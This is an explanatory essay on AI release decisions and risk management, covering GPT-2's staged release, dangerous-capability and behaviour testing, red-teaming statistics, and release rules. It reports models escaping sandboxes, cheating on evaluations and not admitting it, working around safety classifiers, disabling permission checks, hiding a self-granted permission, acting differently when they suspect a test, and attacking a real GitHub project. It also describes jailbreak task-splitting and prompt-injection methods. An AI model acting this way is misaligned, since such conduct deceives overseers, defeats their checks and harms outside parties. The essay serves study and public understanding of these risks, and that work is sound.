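# How AI models are released and their risks managed after launch, and why there are no agreed norms

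## What a release decision is and why AI has no standard one

A release decision is an AI developer's choice of whether to make a model available outside the organisation that built it and, if so, when, to whom and in what form. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because their developers have the least experience of what people will do with them. Frontier developers broadly agree that they should test a model for dangerous abilities, add protections, decide on release, and then monitor what happens after launch. But they have no common rule for how much risk is acceptable, no body with the authority to set one, and no agreed view of what a developer owes the public after release.

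### From training to release

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, images or other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer then combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window or web access, to make a usable system. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has used.

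Several of these stages involve safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance of misuse or misbehaviour, or the harm it causes. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous output and limiting who may use the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Internal deployment means a developer's own staff using a model for practical work, before or without release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. They expected developers to keep some of their strongest systems in-house for longer, possibly permanently, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to its owner than the revenue from selling access to it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers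 Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) described developers increasingly using highly capable models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight.

Release means making a model, or part of it, available outside the organisation that built it. The developer may keep the model on its own servers and let people use it through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Or it may publish open weights, the model's trained parameters, for anyone to download, after which it can neither monitor nor recall the copies. There are several levels of access between full secrecy and full openness. The term's usage also varies slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model release" only for access to the underlying model and calls the launch of a finished product "system deployment", while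 companies and journalists usually say "release" for both.

AI models can cause harm before release. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most regulatory duties still take effect when a system is released to outsiders. Public scrutiny also begins at release, and a developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot reverse the decision.

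### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, most of them weights). It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models, but OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and some code for generating text.

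In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still associate with GPT-2.

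OpenAI's February post did not describe a series of stages. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its stance from withholding GPT-2 to what it called a staged release. The term now covers releasing a model to successively larger groups, or releasing successively more capable versions, with time between stages to study risks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in successively larger versions over nine months.

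| Month (2019) | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of GPT-2 outputs; private access to the two larger models for research partners |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, weights and a detector for GPT-2 text |

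(OpenAI's early posts give the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters. OpenAI later put this down to a counting error.)

Partners used the time between releases to study the models. In a Cornell University survey, 72% of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first selected the better GPT-2 samples. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI reported in August that a deployed detector of machine-written text would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and that existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s.

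OpenAI still released the full model in November. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI described as too low for the detector to work alone. Two other findings supported release. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

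### What the critics said

Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement. Many thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press attention. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the move a publicity stunt. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that secrecy would hurt students and researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups, who could rebuild the model from the published paper. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that the lab was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

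The most developed argument against OpenAI came from Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society can protect itself from destructive technologies only by restricting access. Deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so publicity is the better defence. Zhang considered GPT-2 deceptive and added that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. He allowed that a short delay could make sense for a particularly dangerous deceptive tool, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. The argument is weaker for spam and phishing, where the harm comes partly from volume and a wary public still has to sort through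 the messages.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in a look back at the year that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to build norms for publishing risky research, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

### What GPT-2 left unsettled

OpenAI never stated what result would end a stage or stop the process. For the May release, it listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others would replicate the work, evidence of actual use, and demand for beneficial uses. It did not rank them or set a cut-off. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, without saying which findings or how much misuse. By November the evidence was mixed, and another developer could have decided to wait after seeing the same results.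 Readers found the text convincing, extremists could adapt the model, and detection fell short of what the company had said a working detector would need.

The episode also did not show whether staging the release had worked. There was little visible misuse, but that could be because the delay had given people time to prepare or because the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

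A developer that withholds a model can delay access only until a competitor releases a similar one. Some organisations followed OpenAI's lead on GPT-2. Hugging Face, which builds tools for language models, declined to release the large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar model called GROVER. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking with the company and others. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, however, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication before OpenAI had released the original, and argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated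 GPT-2, and it complained that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation about unreleased work.

### No standard and nobody to set one

Two years later, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" as a partial remedy. The board would choose who gets early access, because when the developer chooses, an outside auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access.

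Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that there was no overarching standard for responsible release, no standards body to form a consensus on one, and no default convener for the discussion. There was also no clear test of when a system is safe enough for the public, and no usual length for a staged release. In practice, the organisations that built the systems made the release decisions. Large companies had moved towards keeping their language models closed since GPT-2, while groups founded on openness continued to publish theirs. Solaiman also noted that nobody can enforce responsible release without first defining it.

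As of December 2026, no body sets a standard for release across the whole field, and each developer still decides for itself when a model is safe enough to launch, unless a government steps in. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some risk management practices into legal requirements, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, noted in February. Some companies are also looking for shared measures. In July, Techzine reported that Anthropic was seeking a common framework for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

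### Steps, bar and duties

A full release process has six steps. The developer gathers evidence about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. It decides whether to release the model and chooses who gets access. After launch, it monitors use and corrects problems. At launch and afterwards, it also discloses what it found and what it did.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a recent example. OpenAI has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. Such frameworks usually contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According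 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company responded with stricter isolation, a behaviour test the model had to pass before staff could use it, and monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that customers in a programme called Daybreak got the model first. OpenAI therefore staged this release by customer group, rather than by model size as it had with GPT-2. It also published a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, results and safeguards. Later that month OpenAI (2026) amended the card because a misconfigured test had produced wrong scores on a health benchmark.

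A deployment correction is a change that a developer makes to a released model, or to who can access it and how, to reduce a risk found after launch. It can go as far as withdrawing the model. In 2022, Meta took down the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days because people had pointed out risks such as disinformation, a case Solaiman cites.

Developers could agree on all these steps and still disagree about the release bar, the level of remaining risk above which a developer will not release. An outsider can check whether a company ran a test or published a system card, but setting the bar requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable for the sake of the benefits, and no procedure can make that judgement. Two companies might each write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and still accept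 different levels of risk.

They may also be measuring different risks. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Marginal risk is what a release adds to the risk already posed by other models and tools. A model with high residual risk can have low marginal risk if something equally capable is already free to download. Anandkumar's objection in 2019 was about marginal risk. OpenAI itself used the same reasoning in May of that year, when it justified releasing the 355-million-parameter model partly by saying that many others could already train one like it.

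In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model was more persistent than earlier ones when a task got difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and meeting that bar. A company that cared more about persistence might have released it. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the decision but told reporters, in a story carried by KBC, that safety "should not be left purely in the hands of the developers".

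Researchers disagree about how far a developer's responsibility extends after launch. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language researchers thought that professionals should be held responsible for the misuse of systems they release. What a developer can do after launch also depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. After OpenAI published the full GPT-2 weights in November 2019, it could study misuse and warn people about it, but it could not withdraw the model. A promise to monitor and correct therefore commits a hosting company to far more than a publisher of open weights. A developer that can withdraw a model also has some reason to accept more uncertainty at launch than one that cannot.

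## Gathering evidence before launch

Before launch, a developer identifies the harms it is worried about and tests whether the model has the abilities that would make them possible. It also studies how the model behaves of its own accord, has people attack the safeguards, and usually lets some outsiders run tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers all of this in more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer of them, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

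### Threat models

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, what they would need, and what an AI model could supply that they lack. The developer uses the judgement of experts on weapons, crime or accidents to draw up a list of abilities to test for, often with a threshold for each.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. For cyberattacks, Anthropic distinguishes models that assist human attackers (Tier 1) from models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods (Tier 2). It also considers two risks from autonomy. One is that a misaligned model, meaning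 one that acts against its developer's intentions, does lasting damage in a sensitive setting. The other is that a model automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

The main danger is that a developer will not test for a harm it has not thought of or has put aside. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the company's closest tracking to risks that meet five criteria, including being measurable. The same update moved persuasion out of the framework, and OpenAI now handles it through other policies. Anthropic does have a tier for harmful manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range for the higher tier in a simulated influence campaign, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests its argument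 about misalignment on eight claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. That claim has to rest on judgement, because no test covers scenarios the developer did not identify.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, the developer gives the model tasks that someone causing the harm would have to complete, and compares its score with that of human experts or with a mark set in advance. These are some of the results for Mythos 5.1:

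| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Plan how to acquire a pathogen, from start to finish | 0.81 and 0.87 on two tasks; Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Virology questions with images | Answer specialist questions | 0.58; human experts averaged 0.221 |
| DNA screening | Design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens |
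| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working attacks | 245 of 250 attempts; the earlier Mythos 5 managed 221 |
| ExploitBench | Attack known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Full success in 222 of 410 runs |

Anthropic also asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means advice as good as a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

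Anthropic concluded from this evidence that it should treat the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reviewers had found it weak at original ideas and strategic judgement, and prone to mistakes that only a specialist would catch. One exercise supports this conclusion less well. Teams of biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice a trade-off that the model had omitted.

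High scores become uninformative once models pass nearly every test. Recent models beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its own staff, who had used the model in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the biology scores keep rising and that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

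A model can also score too high by cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). For example, they looked up answers online or probed the software running the test. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models both described it and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its cheating monitor may have missed some cases.

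### Why weak elicitation understates capability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through better prompts, better tools, more computing time or more attempts. A test result shows only what the model did with one set-up. If the model fails, someone with a better set-up may still get it to succeed, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Repetition alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. But an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Encouragement also helped Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench. In half of the runs, the testing software told it to keep trying whenever it gave up early. It reached an average of 12.61 of the 16 steps towards a full attack in those runs, compared with 11.80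 without the prompt.

Test results can also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task so that results stay comparable. It has used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects that bigger budgets could raise performance, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI could therefore tell that the models were at least that capable, but not at what point they would start to fail.

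Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. A model that refuses questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if it is able to answer them, and a jailbreak could later draw out the answers. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic used one for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 partly because of weaknesses its reviewers saw, but it suspected that some of these were more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the finished model.

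Developers' tests do not always draw out a model's full capabilities. In a 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities as a result. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving their elicitation methods. In response, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

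### Tests of the model's own behaviour

Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody directs it to cause harm. Researchers place it in simulated situations, read transcripts from training and internal use, and examine activity inside the network. They then estimate how often it lies, breaks rules or hides what it has done, and compare these rates with those of earlier models.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds in full. The model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 did, but ignored explicit limits less often. During internal use, Anthropic caught it working around safety classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content) and launching helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of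 the outputs that Anthropic monitored, or fewer than 100 per million.

A model's safety test results can differ considerably depending on its set-up. Anthropic sent one model harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often its responses gave no help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API with no added instructions and 99.53% on the Claude website, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions. A business that builds on the API without such instructions gets a result closer to the lower figure.

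A behaviour test can find only the problems that its scenarios bring out. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests had thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Bad conduct can also look innocent in a transcript. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the code and called this tidying up. Anthropic's tools for reading the network's internal activity labelled the removal a "cleanup to avoid detection".

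### Models that suspect a test

Researchers call a model aware of a test when the possibility that it is being evaluated appears in its reasoning or internal activity. This is a problem because the model may then act differently from how it would in real use. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its behaviour tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behaviour tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that this suspicion was most common in the scenarios that matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown.

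If a model only sometimes suspects it is being tested, researchers can check whether it behaves worse in the transcripts where it doesn't suspect a test. A model that almost always suspected one would leave them hardly any transcripts for that comparison. They could rely more on monitoring the model in use, but that is getting harder too. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute's pre-launch tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

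Good test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Suspicion of being tested also appeared in its output more often than in that of earlier Claude models, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement could come from better training, greater suspicion, or both.

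A model can consider that something may be a test without believing it. If Mythos 5.2 considers this just as often during ordinary work, its good behaviour in tests may carry over. Checking this takes a lot of data from real use, and a developer has little before launch. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that more capable models will probably also be better at concealing their awareness of being tested. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

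A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify attacking them. Anthropic noted that the test ran without the safeguards it uses on its general-release models.

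### Red-teaming the safeguards

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The developer supplies attackers, time and rules about what counts as a success, then has to judge how serious the successful attacks are. Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

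Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It never got a working attack from Fable alone, and it found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many tasks. It reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split the job into harmless-looking pieces, such as fixes, tests and explanations, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those ten led to a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Whether those four count as successes depends on whether the test allows a second model, which real attackers can use. Anthropic expected less capable models to do about as well without Fable's help, which is an argument about marginal risk.

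Two other firms found less. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask Fable 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones (useful for defence as well as attack). Two of the dual-use questions drew useful information, and none of the harmful ones did.

Results like these depend on how hard the attackers try. Seventy-four hours is about two weeks' work for one person, while a popular model faces many people for months after launch. Finding no flaws is most informative when the red team was skilled, had plenty of time and knew how the safeguards worked.

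### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if a large test finds no failures, a model may still fail many times in use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper limit after *n* trials with no failures at roughly 3/*n*.

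If users make a million relevant attempts a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. It is also often doubtful that the trials are independent. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. None of 1,100 attempts succeeded with the full set of safeguards on, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.27%. But the test consisted of 110 scenarios with ten attempts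 at each. If the ten attempts tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 110 and the limit rises to about 2.7%.

The assumptions fail altogether against adaptive attackers, who choose requests based on earlier results rather than at random. They try variations, keep whatever comes closest to working, and reuse or share any method that succeeds. A method that testers never found can therefore succeed almost every time. The 1,100 browser attempts did not test this, because the attacks were written against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1.

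In another of Anthropic's tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without the extra safeguard against prompt injection, 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer on more varied attacks, and 56.87% of its attempts on the same scenarios succeeded. With the safeguard on, the rates were 2.05% and 12.80%.

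Without the extra safeguard, the stronger attacker succeeded only when a cybersecurity classifier had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so one protection had exposed users to a different risk. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real life, where attackers do not know the target in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair reason not to read either 56.87% or 9.26% as a forecast.

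### Outside testing

Outsiders can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners caught it exploiting a flaw to read files outside its sandbox. The partner then discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but acknowledged that outside evaluators, rather than its internal tests, had caught both this incident and the more serious ones in recent cybersecurity evaluations.

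Outside evaluators' conclusions depend on the access and information the developer gives them. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 to study whether the model could automate AI research. METR ran three tests of its own but took most of its evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The model did very well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level at open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR also said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold.

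Outsiders may also test a different version from the one the public gets. Mowshowitz pointed out that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Testing a stronger model erred on the side of caution, but a developer can also make a model more capable after the testers have finished.

### Testing time and late documentation

Testing takes time, and developers are releasing models more often. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Later that month, it described a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower investigations by experts. Automated tests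 can save a lot of time when answers are easy to score, but they are less able to replace experts when a model's weaknesses are in judgement or originality, as Anthropic's biology reviewers found with Mythos 5.1.

Developers sometimes publish a model's safety documentation after the model is already available, or release a model without it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the launch was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. A day later, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". Both companies' explanations depended on labels, "experimental" and "frontier", that developers choose for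 themselves.

The pace had increased further by late 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for the 5.1 models. Anthropic had conceded in that card that its evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had not used the newer model for as long, though it did not think this changed its overall confidence much.

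Anthropic stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, which applies if AI doubles the company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz reported that a day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that the threshold had been met. Anthropic explained that the rule covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and that it had based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz argued that the evidence already pointed to the threshold at launch, citing an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28.

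## Deciding whether to release

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs evidence from tests, a rule for getting from that evidence to a decision, and someone with the authority to apply the rule. Developers use three such rules, often in combination. They require certain safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, build a safety case, or weigh the overall risk against the benefit. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model.

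Take a hypothetical model about which the developer knows the following:

- It could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon.
- A classifier blocks most dangerous requests. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours, but they did not try splitting a job across several accounts.
- In 2% of long tasks, it uses tools that the user has not authorised.
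- It would speed up drug research.

### Capability thresholds

Under a threshold rule, the developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a strict version, in which companies are also prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards are not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies had followed by early 2026.

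The hypothetical model crosses a threshold for biological weapons. At a similar threshold, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. If the developer has all of these in place, it can release the model. The unauthorised tool use doesn't affect this decision unless another threshold covers it.

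Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has a particular safeguard, but checking whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder. The company also has an incentive not to conclude that a model has crossed one. Williams and Freund report that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

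Some thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

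In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky compared early threshold rules to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases and then improves. He argued that waiting for rigorous research could take decades, and that critics should focus on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve open questions. He later led Anthropic's February rewrite.

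### Safety cases

To build a safety case, a developer starts with a claim such as "releasing this model will not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely". It breaks this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the hypothetical model, it would have to show that the classifier catches dangerous requests, that attackers cannot get around it, and that nobody can steal the weights. The second claim is not fully supported, because nobody tested whether attackers could get around the classifier by splitting a job across several accounts. To complete the case, the developer would have to run that test or change the release so that the claim no longer depends on it.

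Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. It concedes that this approach is also a problem, since people may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is structured as a safety case. Its third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. From two of these four lines of evidence, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and from the other two that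 it is "unlikely".

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four independent checks would each miss a badly misaligned model half the time. All four would then miss it one time in 16 (0.5⁴). But if all four fail for the same reason, they would miss it half the time, no better than a single check. The strength of Anthropic's claim therefore depends partly on whether a model that conceals its behaviour in tests could also distort the other evidence.

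In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI noted that other safety-critical industries use safety cases, but described them as an aspiration for its own work. It said safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models behave in new ways at each level of capability.

### Weighing risk against benefit

A developer can also estimate and compare the benefits and harms of a release. Suppose it expects the hypothetical model to save 100 lives a year through faster drug research, but fears an attack that would kill a million people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year (100 ÷ 1,000,000). Release would save more lives than it costs if the added chance is 1 in 100,000, which means 10 expected deaths a year, but not if it is 1 in 2,000,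 which means 500.

The developer cannot determine from its tests which of those figures is closer to the truth. Catastrophic attacks are too rare to provide a usable rate, and 200 hours of red-teaming shows little about how many people would attempt one. The developer has to rely on expert judgement for the estimate, and experts could easily differ by more than the factor of 50 between the two figures.

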